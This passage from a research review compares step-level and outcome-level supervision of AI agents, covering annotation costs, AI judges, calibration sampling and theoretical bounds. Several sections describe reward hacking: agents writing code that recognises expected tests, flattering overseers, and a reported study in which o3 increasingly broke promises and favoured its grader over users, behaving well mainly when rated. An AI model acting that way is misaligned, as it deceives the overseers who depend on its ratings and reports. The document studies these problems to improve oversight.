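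Performance also depends on the overseer's foresight. In the grid game, the researchers added random errors to the approval scores. As the errors grew, agents did the intended task less consistently and needed to plan more steps ahead to compensate. Even with large errors, some planning distance gave good results without hacking, though longer distances made hacking more likely.

Approval must not depend on what happens after a step. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and scoring the result. The model again learned to pass on nationality through its tone. Farquhar and colleagues think overseers should usually predict how useful a step will be without seeing what the agent does next.

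Unlike MONA, relabelling steps with later evidence carries information about the outcome back to earlier steps. The revised labels are more accurate, but they could reward a plan that the annotator never understood. Labels given before the annotator sees the later steps avoid this problem, but leave some mistakes uncorrected. If an annotator approved the harmful edit at step 12 of the coding run, MONA would reinforce it, and the failed tests at step 31 would not reverse that.

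MONA also can't prevent reward hacking within a single step, because the agent still has an incentive to influence that step's rating. It could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers, or tell an overseer what they would like to hear. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the agent explain each action can make this more likely. They advise making steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. For example, if an annotator can't follow a 500-line edit, the agent would need to submit it in smaller parts.

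### Agents that follow the grader

Exploiting a particular error is different from learning a general habit of doing whatever earns a good grade. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for that habit in OpenAI's o3 model. They tested four versions saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, none of which had received safety training.

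A model that follows its grader and a model that follows its users behave identically when both want the same thing. The researchers therefore gave each version false beliefs that put them in conflict. They trained one copy on invented articles and memos which claimed that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on the reverse claims, then measured how often each copy used the style:

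grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

They repeated this for three features of coding style and for conflicts with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. The increase was clear on short Python problems but mixed on a set of more realistic programming exercises. Behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

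The same method worked on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The later version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

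The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had already leaned that way, so the change in a gap during training may be more reliable than its size.

If agents respond to human annotators in the same way, high ratings would be weaker evidence of good intentions than they appear. An agent could behave well at every step it expected someone to rate, and differently at other steps. Correcting it might not help much. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, that punishing bad behaviour may teach a model only what the grader rewards and leave its underlying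 preferences unchanged.

However, the grader in these experiments was a program that scores code, not a human annotator. Højmark and colleagues didn't compare step ratings with outcome labels, and their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested. Rating every step could make the problem worse by giving an agent more chances to learn what annotators like, or reduce it by making bad methods harder to hide.

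Developers could test whether step ratings make an agent more inclined to please annotators by training two otherwise identical agents, one on step ratings and one on outcome labels. They could then give copies of each agent opposite beliefs about what annotators reward, while holding constant what users want. If behaviour differed more between the copies trained on step ratings, those ratings would have increased the agent's tendency to please the annotator.

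## What step labels cost and how models extend them

Training an agent on step ratings requires thousands of ratings, and each one takes an annotator time. Few studies report how much time, and those that do measure different kinds of work.

### Measured costs

Deshpande and colleagues give some of the fullest figures on labeling time. Their annotators took about 30 minutes to look for errors in every span of a run for a research question, and about 40 minutes for a coding task. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds of about 20 minutes each, bringing the totals to roughly 110 and 120 minutes. Checking took about 70% of that time. At those rates, labeling and checking all 148 runs would take nearly 280 hours.

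The annotators earned $12.66 per run, or $19 to $25 an hour for the first pass. These figures probably exclude the researchers' checking time. Nobody verified facts outside the log, such as whether a web page contained what the agent reported, which would have taken more time.

In *Counsel*, three experienced data scientists had the narrower job of deciding whether AI judges were justified in flagging steps that seemed wrong. This took about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 minutes for a data-analysis run. The reviewers skipped runs without flags, so these times don't include finding errors that the judges missed.

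Outcome labels also take a lot of work when no automatic test can decide whether the agent succeeded. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts on 1,128 runs by agents that operated computers and phones. Three people independently read each run, including every screenshot, thought and action, and wrote down their reasons. All three agreed on 75% of runs. Two senior reviewers discussed the others, and the team discarded 109 runs with quality problems.

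The annotation took roughly 800 hours, or about 43 minutes per run. Besides giving each run a verdict, annotators recorded what caused each failure and graded the successful runs for efficiency. A later check of 373 difficult runs still found 18 wrong verdicts.

| What people did | Source | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Found errors in research runs | Deshpande and colleagues | 30 minutes, or 110 with checking |
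| Found errors in coding runs | Deshpande and colleagues | 40 minutes, or 120 with checking |
| Reviewed flagged errors in customer-service runs | *Counsel* | 20 minutes |
| Reviewed flagged errors in data-analysis runs | *Counsel* | 30 minutes |
| Gave three independent verdicts, plus review | Sun and colleagues | 43 minutes |

The table suggests that much of the cost of labeling comes from reading the run. Someone who has to read a whole run to judge its outcome could therefore label its steps for less than a separate annotation would cost. The table doesn't show that step labels cost two or three times as much as outcome labels, because the runs and the amount of checking differed.

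### Projecting the cost of a larger project

Robot video is fairly easy to budget for because its length is known in advance. Suppose a team wants to label 1,000 runs of four minutes each, or 4,000 minutes of video. At the speeds measured in the Grana study, in minutes of work per minute of video, labelling them would take:

- Direct scores: 4,000 × 2.6 ÷ 60 = 173 hours
- Boundaries and action quality: 4,000 × 1.5 ÷ 60 = 100 hours

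Corrections widen the gap. Grana's reviewers sent back 24% of the direct scores and 10% of the others. If annotators had to redo all of these, and reviewers rejected the new versions at the same rates, the direct scores would take about 228 hours in total and the others about 111, not counting the reviewers' time.

For 1,000 coding runs like those of Deshpande and colleagues, the first pass of labeling would take 667 hours. Four rounds of checking would bring the total to 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

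It is less clear how annotation time changes as text runs get longer. The coding runs had about four times as many spans as the research runs (an average of 32.6 versus 8.3), but the first pass took only a third longer. This may be because annotators spend much of their time understanding the task, whatever the length of the run. They can also skim repeated commands and familiar output.

A straight line through those two averages gives a fixed time of about 27 minutes per run, plus 25 seconds per span. At that rate, annotating a run of 400 spans would take a little over three hours. If annotation time for a coding run instead grew in proportion to its length, the same run would take more than eight hours. But two averages from different kinds of task are very weak evidence for a run that long.

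The number of steps can also be a poor guide to review time. The data-analysis runs in *Counsel* typically had fewer steps than the customer-service runs, yet took 50% longer to review. Their steps contained more text, and the code was harder to evaluate.

Cost could even grow faster than length if later steps depend on much earlier ones. For example, an annotator who sees tests fail at step 300 may have to search a long way back for the cause. In the extreme case, which nobody attempts in practice, an annotator would compare every step with every previous step. A 40-step run would need 780 comparisons and a 400-step run 79,800, about 100 times as many for ten times the length. Long runs may also need more checking, since annotators seem to agree less about them.

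Developers can get more use from human labels in three main ways. They can train a reward model on a small labelled set, choose more carefully what people label, or have models write the labels and people check them.

### Training a reward model on a small set

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a few hours of labelling can achieve on a simple task. An agent had to find and eat apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. In another version, it had to avoid touching certain blocks.

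The researchers first paid 20 people to explore the arena safely, and trained a model on the recordings to predict what the agent would see after each action. This simulator could produce video of things the agent had never done, including dangerous ones. A contractor then made reward sketches of short clips of the simulated video. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and went below zero near a hazard.

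One contractor drew 500 of these sketches in eight hours, which gave about 20,000 reward values, or 42 a minute. Deshpande and colleagues' annotators covered less than one span a minute in the coding runs. This comparison overstates the sketches' advantage, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and the 20,000 values therefore represent far fewer separate judgments.

A reward model trained on the sketches then did most of the scoring. Each time the agent planned, it simulated 128 possible futures of 100 steps each and needed a score for all 12,800 predicted frames. It planned up to 18 times per episode, so a single episode could use about 230,000 scores, more than ten times as many as the contractor had supplied in those eight hours.

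In the version with the cliff edge, the agent ate two of the three apples on average. Its performance didn't improve noticeably after about 250 sketches, so labelling more of the same kind of material would probably have been wasted effort.

However, the project needed much more human work than the ten person-hours of labelling. Exploring the arena took another 160 person-hours. The researchers also had to program a bonus for eating an apple, because the sketches alone would have taught the agent to walk up to one and stand there. It is also much easier to see how far an agent is from an apple than to judge whether an edit to a shared helper function was sensible.

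### Choosing what to label

Labels are less useful when they cover the wrong moments. Only about ten of Rahtz and colleagues' first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple, because the simulator had generated them from random actions. When the researchers replaced the sketches with three labels for good, unsafe and neutral moments, the resulting agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently, because the reward model had too few examples of success to learn from.

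For the second round, they used the reward model to find its own likely mistakes. The software started with a sequence of actions and calculated how a small change to each one would affect the predicted reward. It adjusted the actions repeatedly to make that prediction as high or as low as possible, and the simulator turned the result into video.

A high-scoring clip that shows no apple reveals an error that the agent could exploit, and a low-scoring clip in which the agent behaves well reveals the opposite error. The contractor sketched 100 clips of each kind in two hours, adding about 5,000 reward values, and the team retrained the reward model. The team didn't test a version without these 200 sketches, so the study doesn't show how much selecting clips this way helped.

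The same team used a small reward model to decide which existing labels to recheck. They trained it on all the sketches, then ranked the sketches by how badly its predictions fitted them. The worst-fitting sketches often contained significant mistakes, which the team corrected before training and ranking again. A person still has to look at each one, because a correct label for an unusual event may also fit badly.

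Text agents rarely have a simulator that allows this kind of optimisation. A developer could instead collect many real attempts and send people the ones that a reward model scores highest. It could also have several AI judges score each step and ask people about the steps where the judges disagree.

Disagreement between judges misses some errors, though. Sun and colleagues compared 27 AI judges with human verdicts and found that the best judges tended to make mistakes on the same difficult runs. A majority vote among three top judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. If every judge approved the harmful edit at step 12 of the 40-step coding run, a system that selected steps by disagreement would never send that step to a person. People therefore need to label some randomly chosen steps too.

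### Letting models label and people check

AI labels are cheap enough to use on collections too large for people to label. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label 947,383 steps by the kinds of behaviour they contained. People would need more than 19,000 hours to label that many steps at the speed of Deshpande and colleagues' first pass on coding runs.

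Sun and colleagues estimate that judging all 1,019 of their runs with Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $100. The human verdicts took 800 hours, which would cost $16,000 at $20 an hour. Claude agreed with the final human verdict on 89.7% of runs. The published agreement figures imply that a single annotator agreed with the majority of the three annotators on about 92% of runs, although that annotator's own vote counted towards the majority.

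The model's accuracy fell to 69.7% on 284 particularly difficult runs. Across all the judges, wrongly accepting a failed run was three times as common as wrongly rejecting a successful one. Many of the failed runs ended with the agent's message that it had finished, and the judges relied more on that text than on the screenshots.

The researchers then used AI judges to build a training set of about 100,000 samples, keeping only runs on which diverse, strong judges nearly all agreed. A reward model trained on this set was 85.6% accurate on the human-labelled runs and cost 30 to 60 times less than the leading judges. It was only 62.7% accurate on the difficult runs, where judges tend to make the same errors.

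#### Checking only what the model flags

*Counsel* reports that its best judge agreed with people about 88% of the time on where an error was and 65% on why it was an error. The published counts, pooled across all runs, give somewhat lower figures. GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason at length, had the right location for 84% of its flags and both the right location and the right reason for 58%. The figures for Qwen3, the other leading judge, were 87% and 60%.

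People rejected 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's flags outright when it reasoned briefly, compared with 16% when it reasoned at length.

None of these percentages count the errors that a judge missed, but comparing the judges gives some idea of how many there were. People confirmed errors at 362 of the steps that GPT-OSS-120B flagged, but at only 216 of those that Qwen3 flagged in the same runs. At least 362 steps therefore contained errors, and Qwen3 found at most 60% of them. Its flags were usually right, but a developer who looked only at those flags couldn't tell how many errors it had missed.

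The human reviewers could also see the rest of each run, while the judges saw only what had happened up to the step they were judging, which may explain some of the disagreement. The reviewers read the judge's explanation before deciding, so anchoring may account for some of the agreement.

#### Checking a sample of scores

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, had Claude Opus 4.8 score every step, or turn, on four qualities, each from 0 to 1:

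turn score = goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × checking of results)

In one run, the agent had to find a university paper and use it to calculate the volume of a fish bag. It got the right answer but fetched an irrelevant page at turn 3. Claude gave that turn 0.3 for goal alignment, 0.1 for efficiency, 0.2 for use of information and 0.5 for checking, so the turn scored 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.066. The next turn, which found the right source, scored 0.738.

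Each task has its own scoring guide. Experts wrote the guides for 40 tasks, and Claude modeled the rest on those, which people then reviewed. The guides contain 12,541 items across 320 tasks. Grading a run takes about a fifth as many input tokens (pieces of text that the model reads) as producing it.

To check the scores, three experts independently graded 50 turns from 25 tasks. Kappa was 0.851 between Claude and the experts' average, and 0.874 among the experts. This agreement is encouraging, but the two figures aren't quite comparable, because an average of three people contains less random error than one person's scores. Claude and the experts also followed the same guides, so a badly written guide could lead them to the same wrong score.

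The scores did seem useful for choosing training data. Wu and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on 5,000 successful runs with high step scores and another on 5,000 successful runs chosen at random. For the largest model they tested, the average task score was 0.64 with the selected runs and 0.55 with the random ones.

#### Labelling everything twice

Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) did a much more thorough check in *Event2Reward*. They wanted to know when robots stalled, lost progress or recovered. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol first searched each recording for possible events, then looked more closely at the relevant parts. People labelled the same recordings without seeing the model's answers.

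In one collection of 8,146 recordings, the model and the human annotators chose the same main category for 87.56%. The researchers sent 1,370 recordings for a third review because the two labels differed in category or timing, or because information was missing. The third reviewers labeled each recording themselves before looking at the other two labels.

| Third reviewer's conclusion | Recordings | Share |
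|---|---|---|
| Human label was right | 1,079 | 79% |
| Model's label was right | 230 | 17% |
| Both needed revision | 47 | 3% |
| Couldn't decide | 14 | 1% |

Auditors also checked 800 of the 6,776 recordings with no detected conflict and found that 26 needed revision. At their weighted error rate of 3.24%, the whole group would contain about 220 faulty recordings. When these are added to the errors that the third reviewers found, the model's labels needed correction in about 16% of all recordings and the human labels in about 6%.

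Blind labelling measures the model's accuracy well, but it saves no human work if people label everything. It does show how many errors relying on the model would have introduced. A project could label a few hundred recordings this way and then decide whether an error rate of 16% is acceptable for the rest.

A reward model was trained on the reviewed labels and about 20,000 hours of video. After 30 minutes of practice, robots that used the model succeeded in 60% of attempts on three precise insertion tasks, compared with about 23% for robots rewarded only for finishing.

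### What separates high from low agreement

People and models seem to agree most when a label describes something visible, such as a dropped cup or a web page unrelated to the task. Explaining why a step was wrong leaves more room for disagreement, which may be why the judges in *Counsel* did much better at locating errors than at explaining them.

Specific instructions probably help too. In Wu and colleagues' study, kappa was highest for goal alignment, at 0.872, and lowest for checking of results, at 0.829. They suggest that annotators can tell more easily whether an agent is pursuing the right goal than whether it has checked its work enough. With a sample of 50 turns, a difference this small could be due to chance.

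Sun and colleagues also asked AI judges how well an agent's actions matched the user's intent, using one general scoring guide for all tasks. The best judge averaged 58.7% accuracy across the two grades, where guessing would give 50%. Wu and colleagues' guides listed specific behaviour for each task. For an accounting task, a top-scoring plan had to name the five categories for sorting the records and the columns that would link three files. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that the guides caused the difference, but writing task-specific guides is a sensible precaution.

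Agreement is also harder to reach when each label involves several choices. The model in Zhao and colleagues' study picked up to three short quotes from each step, assigned each quote to one of ten groups of behaviour, and then chose a narrower category within that group (46 in total across the groups). If a person and a model agreed 90% of the time at each of the three stages, they would agree on the final label only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

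The 87.56% agreement in Nie and colleagues' study is hard to interpret because they don't report a kappa for it. About 90% of the recordings were failures, and the annotation scheme has two main types of failure. If 85% of the failures were of one type, chance alone would produce agreement on about 75% of them.

How much agreement a project needs depends on how it will use the labels. Zhao and colleagues averaged labels over many runs to compare the habits of different AI models, and random mistakes largely cancel out in such averages. A reward signal for a single step depends much more on whether that step's label is correct. Systematic mistakes are a problem in both cases. If a labelling model always labels long explanations as careful planning, averaging over more steps won't correct the error.

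### The human label as a calibration sample

When models write most of the labels, human labels are mainly used to measure the models' errors. People label a sample of the same steps, and the developer compares the two sets of labels to estimate how often the models are wrong and on which kinds of step. The size of this calibration sample determines which errors the developer can detect.

If a fraction *e* of the model's labels are wrong, a random sample of *n* independent labels will contain no wrong labels with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. The table's figures apply only if people recognise every wrong label they check.

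| Labels checked | Highest plausible error rate if people find no errors (95% confidence) | Chance of finding an error if 1% are wrong | Chance of finding an error if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 39% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Over 99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 99% | 95% |

A sample of 50 turns, like the one in Wu and colleagues' study, can show whether a judge is broadly reliable. But if the judge badly misgraded 1% of turns, there would be a 61% chance that the sample included none of them. Nie and colleagues learned much more by auditing 800 recordings, 26 of which were faulty. If we treat the 800 as a simple random sample, the error rate is roughly 2% to 5%. At the observed rate, an audit of only 50 recordings would have had about a one in five chance of finding no faulty ones.

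Steps from the same run provide less information than the table assumes, because a judge that misunderstands a task may mislabel many of its steps. A common adjustment is:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of steps checked per run, and *r* measures how strongly errors within a run are correlated. If people check all 40 steps in each of 75 runs and *r* is 0.2, the 3,000 checked steps provide only as much information as about 340 independent ones. Checking two steps from each of 1,500 runs would provide as much as 2,500 independent steps. But people may have to read most of a run to judge two of its steps. At 40 minutes per run, the 75 runs would take 50 hours and the 1,500 runs could take 1,000.

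The sample also has to include steps that the model approved. Suppose a model labels 10,000 steps and flags 150 as errors. People check every flag and confirm 120. They also check 300 of the 9,850 approved steps at random and find two more errors. The best estimate is that the model missed about 66 errors, but the plausible range is roughly 8 to 235. The model might therefore have caught anywhere from 34% to 94% of the errors.

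Developers can narrow that range by checking more of the steps where mistakes are most likely or most harmful, then weighting the results to match the full collection. For a coding agent, these steps might include deleting files, editing shared code and claiming success at the end. Nie and colleagues similarly audited every successful run with a recovery or several events, but only a sample of most other types.

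A calibration sample can also go out of date. If an agent learns to exploit the labelling model's errors, as Cabi and colleagues' robots did with their reward model, an older sample may contain few examples of the new behaviour. Rahtz and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out sketches was a fairly poor guide to the agent's performance, partly because those sketches didn't cover everything the agent later did. Each new version of an agent therefore needs some fresh human labels, both on its highest-scoring runs and on a random sample.

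## When step labels add information that outcomes lack

Even perfect step labels would be wasted effort if a developer could infer the same information from outcomes. Two theoretical papers reach seemingly opposite conclusions about whether that is possible, but they can both be right because they describe different kinds of task. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes is not much harder than learning from step rewards. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) proves that outcomes can provide almost no information about early steps.

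### Recovering step rewards from totals

Suppose a run's total reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps, but the developer sees only the total. If different runs combine the steps in different ways, the totals can reveal the parts:

- Reading the documentation and searching the code: total 0.5
- Reading the documentation and running the tests: total 0.7
- Searching the code and running the tests: total 0.6

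Only one set of values fits all three: 0.3 for reading, 0.2 for searching and 0.4 for testing.

Jia and colleagues do this on a larger scale with least squares. From a set of candidate reward models, they pick the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. They use it to fill in the missing step rewards in a second batch of runs, which an ordinary training algorithm can then learn from. Their main theorem limits the error:

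error ≤ constant × *H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(|*R*|/*δ*) ÷ *n*)

The error is the gap between the total reward an agent would really earn on average and the total that the fitted model predicts. The other symbols are:

- *H*: the number of steps in a run
- *n*: the number of runs with a recorded total
- |*R*|: the number of candidate reward models, which must include the correct one
- *δ*: the chance that the bound fails, such as 0.05
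- *C*: the coverage coefficient

Coverage describes how well the recordings represent a new agent's behaviour. The ratio for a given situation and action is how often the new agent gets there and takes that action, divided by how often the recorded agent did. *C* is the largest of these ratios across all situations and actions. If the new agent runs the full tests after editing a shared helper in 60% of its runs, and the recorded agent did so in 3%, then *C* is at least 20. If the recorded agent never did, *C* is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

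The error falls with the square root of *n* and grows with *H*^(3/2), so keeping it constant on runs ten times as long could take 1,000 times as many runs, even if coverage stayed the same. This cubic growth is still far slower than exponential growth, where each extra step multiplies the number of runs needed by a constant factor.

For tasks where the step rewards add up to the outcome reward, Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that learning from outcomes takes about *H* times as many runs as learning from step rewards, where *H* is the number of steps. A 40-step task would need roughly 40 times as many runs. But a fully labelled run also needs 40 labels instead of one, so the number of human judgments could be about the same. Step labels would still save work if annotators spend most of their time reading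 the run. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, derives a somewhat smaller factor for chains of reasoning, about *H* ÷ ln *H*, which is 6.7 at 20 steps and 21.7 at 100.

### Why the errors can't hide

A fitted model could match the recorded totals while misjudging individual steps. It might overrate an early step by 0.3 and underrate a later one by 0.3, and these errors would cancel whenever an agent took both steps. An agent that took only the early step would then get too much credit.

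The proof shows that such errors can't be both large and common. It relies on the Markov property, which means what happens next depends on the present situation and action, not on how the run got there. If many runs pass through the same situation, their beginnings and endings will therefore occur in different combinations. An overrated beginning may cancel an underrated ending in some of those runs, but in others the errors will change the total, unless the error is nearly the same for every beginning and, likewise, for every ending.

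A good fit to the totals therefore means the errors vary little around every situation the recorded agent visited often. Situations where the errors vary widely must be rare in the recordings, and the new agent can reach them at most *C* times as often. Most of the new agent's runs avoid these situations, and the errors in those runs add up to very little.

These results apply to a fixed set of recordings. When an agent gathers its own data, fitting the reward model before the agent explores can fail, because the agent may never collect the runs that would correct the model. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by learning the reward model and the agent's behaviour together, and find that outcomes are then nearly as good as step rewards if a related kind of coverage is bounded. However, outcomes can be inadequate even when runs are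 short. The same paper constructs a family of two-step problems in which the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features in the reward formula if the agent sees only outcomes, but only quadratically if it sees step rewards.

### Advantage as a step reward

Developers can also produce step rewards without human labels by restarting an agent from chosen points to estimate its chance of success, as Shen and colleagues did. Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage of any fixed agent, which can be calculated from these estimates, works as a step reward, in the sense that the behaviour with the highest total advantage also has the highest true reward. The expected result, *Q*, doesn't always work.

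Their counterexample has two steps. In software terms, an agent first rewrites a function or patches it, then finishes the job carefully or carelessly. The reference agent, whose *Q* and advantage supply the rewards, always rewrites. It would finish carelessly after either first step, so it earns nothing.

| Behaviour | True reward | Total of *Q* | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite, finish carefully | 1.00 | 0 + 1.00 = 1.00 | 0 + 1.00 = 1.00 |
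| Rewrite, finish carelessly | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Patch, finish carefully | 0.67 | 0.50 + 0.67 = 1.17 | 0.50 + 0.17 = 0.67 |
| Patch, finish carelessly | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | 0.50 + 0 = 0.50 |

An agent trained on *Q* would patch the function and earn 0.67 when it could have earned 1. *Q* for the first step already includes what the reference agent would earn at the second, so adding the *Q* values for both steps counts some of the reward twice. Advantage subtracts the expected result at each step, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum, much as they do when a developer rewards the change in a progress curve.

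Given this result, human annotators wouldn't have to keep up with an agent that changes during training. They could compare steps with one fixed agent, such as last month's version, although they would still have to know that agent well. The training algorithm also has to account for ratings beyond the next one. TAMER uses only the next rating, so it would choose the patch here, which has an advantage of 0.50, over the rewrite, which has an advantage of zero.

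The theorem assumes that the developer knows how the environment responds to every action and can estimate advantage accurately in any state the agent might reach. In practice, this requires starting runs from almost any step, which the developer can't do when the agent is talking with a real customer.

It also takes many runs. If an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs started just before a harmful edit and 60 of 100 started just after it, the estimated drop of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points. Measuring every step of a 40-step run with the same precision would take about 4,000 more runs.

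### The critical horizon

Emadi models a process in which later steps gradually blur the effect of earlier ones. The paper covers both factories and AI reasoning, where an inspector trying to find which stage caused a failure may see only whether the final product is good.

Let Δ² measure how different the work looks immediately after a good version of step *t* and after a bad one. At most a fraction *η* of that difference survives each later step, so:

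signal in the outcome ≤ *η*^(*H* − *t*) × Δ²

Telling good from bad takes roughly one divided by this signal in runs. With *n* runs, the furthest step that a developer could hope to judge from outcomes is this far from the end:

critical horizon ≈ ln(*n* × Δ²) ÷ ln(1/*η*)

Emadi works through a 50-stage semiconductor process with a signal strength Δ² of 0.2 and 10,000 test wafers. If *η* is 0.85, the critical horizon is ln(2,000) ÷ ln(1/0.85), or about 47 steps, so final tests can't reliably assess the earliest stages. If *η* is 0.90, the horizon is about 72 steps, which covers the whole process. Doubling the number of wafers extends the horizon by only about four steps at 0.85 and seven at 0.90.

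The formula gives an upper limit, so a step inside the horizon may still be hard to judge. In one of Emadi's simulations, the predicted limit was 26 steps, but a simple test was already no better than guessing at about 23. For real agents, *η* is also unknown, so a developer would have to estimate it by grouping situations into a few types and measuring how often each type leads to the others.

#### A weak signal can mean two things

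With 10,000 runs and a success rate near 50%, a bad step at the edge of the critical horizon lowers the chance of success by only about half a percentage point. Someone who cares only about success might reasonably ignore such a step.

One possible reason is that later stages repair earlier faults. Emadi gives the example of a polishing stage that turns many marginal products into good ones, which makes it harder to tell from the finished product what went wrong earlier. In that example *η* is at most 0.65, and data from the 10,000 wafers could be used to trace faults back no more than about 18 stages.

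The other possibility is that later mistakes hide a fatal error. Suppose all 40 steps of a task must be right, and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time. After a correct first step, it succeeds about once in 6,000 attempts. After a wrong one, it never succeeds. In 1,000 runs, a developer would probably see no successes in either case. But if the agent improved to 99% per step, it would succeed 68% of the time after a correct first step and still never after a wrong one. Step labels are especially useful before that improvement, because they can identify errors that will matter once the agent is better at the other steps.

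### Parallel runs and checkpoints

Runs of an agent from the same starting point tend to repeat the same mistakes, so they provide less information than independent runs, just as steps checked within one run do. With a correlation of 0.2 between their results, ten runs are worth 3.6 independent ones and 500 are worth about five. The equivalent number of independent runs can never exceed one divided by the correlation. In Emadi's test on school maths problems, the correlation was about 0.49 and 16 runs were worth only 2.2 independent ones. Even five times as much data would extend the 47-step horizon by only about ten steps.

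This limit matters for lessons that should hold across many tasks. A developer can estimate the chance of success from one saved point by sampling each continuation separately, so every extra run improves the estimate.

Checkpoints, where someone inspects the work partway through, help much more because the effect of a step has to survive only until the next inspection. In the 50-stage process with *η* at 0.85, the minimum number of wafers is about 17,000 with only a final test. Adding one accurate inspection at stage 25 reduces it to about 290.

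Emadi proves that when every stage loses signal equally, evenly spaced checkpoints are best for the step that is hardest to judge. With *m* checkpoints, the longest gap can't be shorter than *H* ÷ (*m* + 1), rounded up, which even spacing achieves. In a 20-step simulation with three checkpoints, even spacing gave a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for three other arrangements.

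Checkpoints should be closer together in stages that lose more signal. In an invented 50-step customer journey, the early steps keep 60% of the signal and the later ones 95%. With data from 1,000 customers, a single checkpoint must come by step 16, so halfway would be too late. By the same calculation, a checkpoint after about step 7 would help most with the step that is hardest to judge.

For human oversight, this suggests a compromise between labelling every step and labelling only the result. On the 40-step coding run, an inspector could check the state of the work after steps 10, 20 and 30. The check after step 20 would come eight steps after the harmful edit and 11 steps before the agent ran the full tests. It would catch the problem only if the inspector ran those tests, since someone who just read the log would find nothing wrong. By Emadi's formula, a run ten times as long needs roughly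 six times as many checkpoints to keep the amount of data manageable.

### When every step must be right

A project still has to combine its step labels, and averaging them can be badly misleading. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time averages 99 correct steps out of 100. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the result, it succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

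Averages of step labels can even rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose two agents each take 100 steps per run. One makes exactly one fatal mistake in every run, while the other makes no mistakes in half its runs and ten in each of the rest. The first agent has the higher average, 99 correct steps per run against 95, but it never succeeds, while the second succeeds half the time.

Emadi examined 50 AI solutions to the maths problems and found eight with a step score of at least 0.80 but a wrong final answer. In six of those eight, every step had passed. The scores came from an imperfect automatic check that couldn't detect errors in how the model had set up the problem, so these cases partly reflect bad step labels.

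Multiplying the step scores matches the goal better than adding them, but a weak agent learns very little from the product. At 95% accuracy on each of 100 steps, the training signal from the product is about 0.6% as strong as the signal from the sum. Emadi therefore suggests starting with the sum and gradually giving the product more weight as the agent improves.

The product is also wrong for tasks that allow repairs. In the 40-step coding run, a zero for the harmful edit would make the product zero, even though the agent fixed the damage and passed every test.

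### How coverage reconciles the two results

Emadi attributes the disagreement with Jia and colleagues to a difference in coverage. Jia and colleagues' theorem is useful when *C* stays reasonably small, but in the deep processes Emadi studies, where any step may fail, *C* grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The table shows why. The recorded agent sometimes makes mistakes, and the developer wants to train one that never does. In the third column, a mistake changes every later situation, so *C* is one divided by the recorded agent's chance of taking 40 correct steps. In the last column, mistakes have no effect on later situations.

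| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all 40 are right | *C* if mistakes are permanent | *C* if mistakes leave no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 1.5 | 1.01 |
| 90% | 1.5% | 68 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 0.013% | 7,500 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 2 |

Coverage therefore depends on the agent as well as the task. A very reliable agent produces enough flawless runs to learn from, even when mistakes are permanent.

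However, Ren and Xie show that good coverage isn't always enough when a task succeeds only if every step does. For example, a lock might have 40 switches and open only when all of them are in the right position. In recordings of random attempts, each switch is right half the time, so *C* is only 2. But almost every attempt fails, and a failure doesn't show which switches were wrong. Their bound implies that, in the worst case, a learner would need about 275 billion recorded outcomes to get within an eighth of the best possible success rate. One attempt with a correct label for each switch would reveal the combination.

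This doesn't contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which applies only when the outcome is a sum of step rewards. A developer could make the lock meet this condition by including "no mistakes so far" in the situation and giving a single reward at the end. But *C* would then rise to 1.1 trillion, and the problem would be just as hard.

#### Which agent tasks fit which theory

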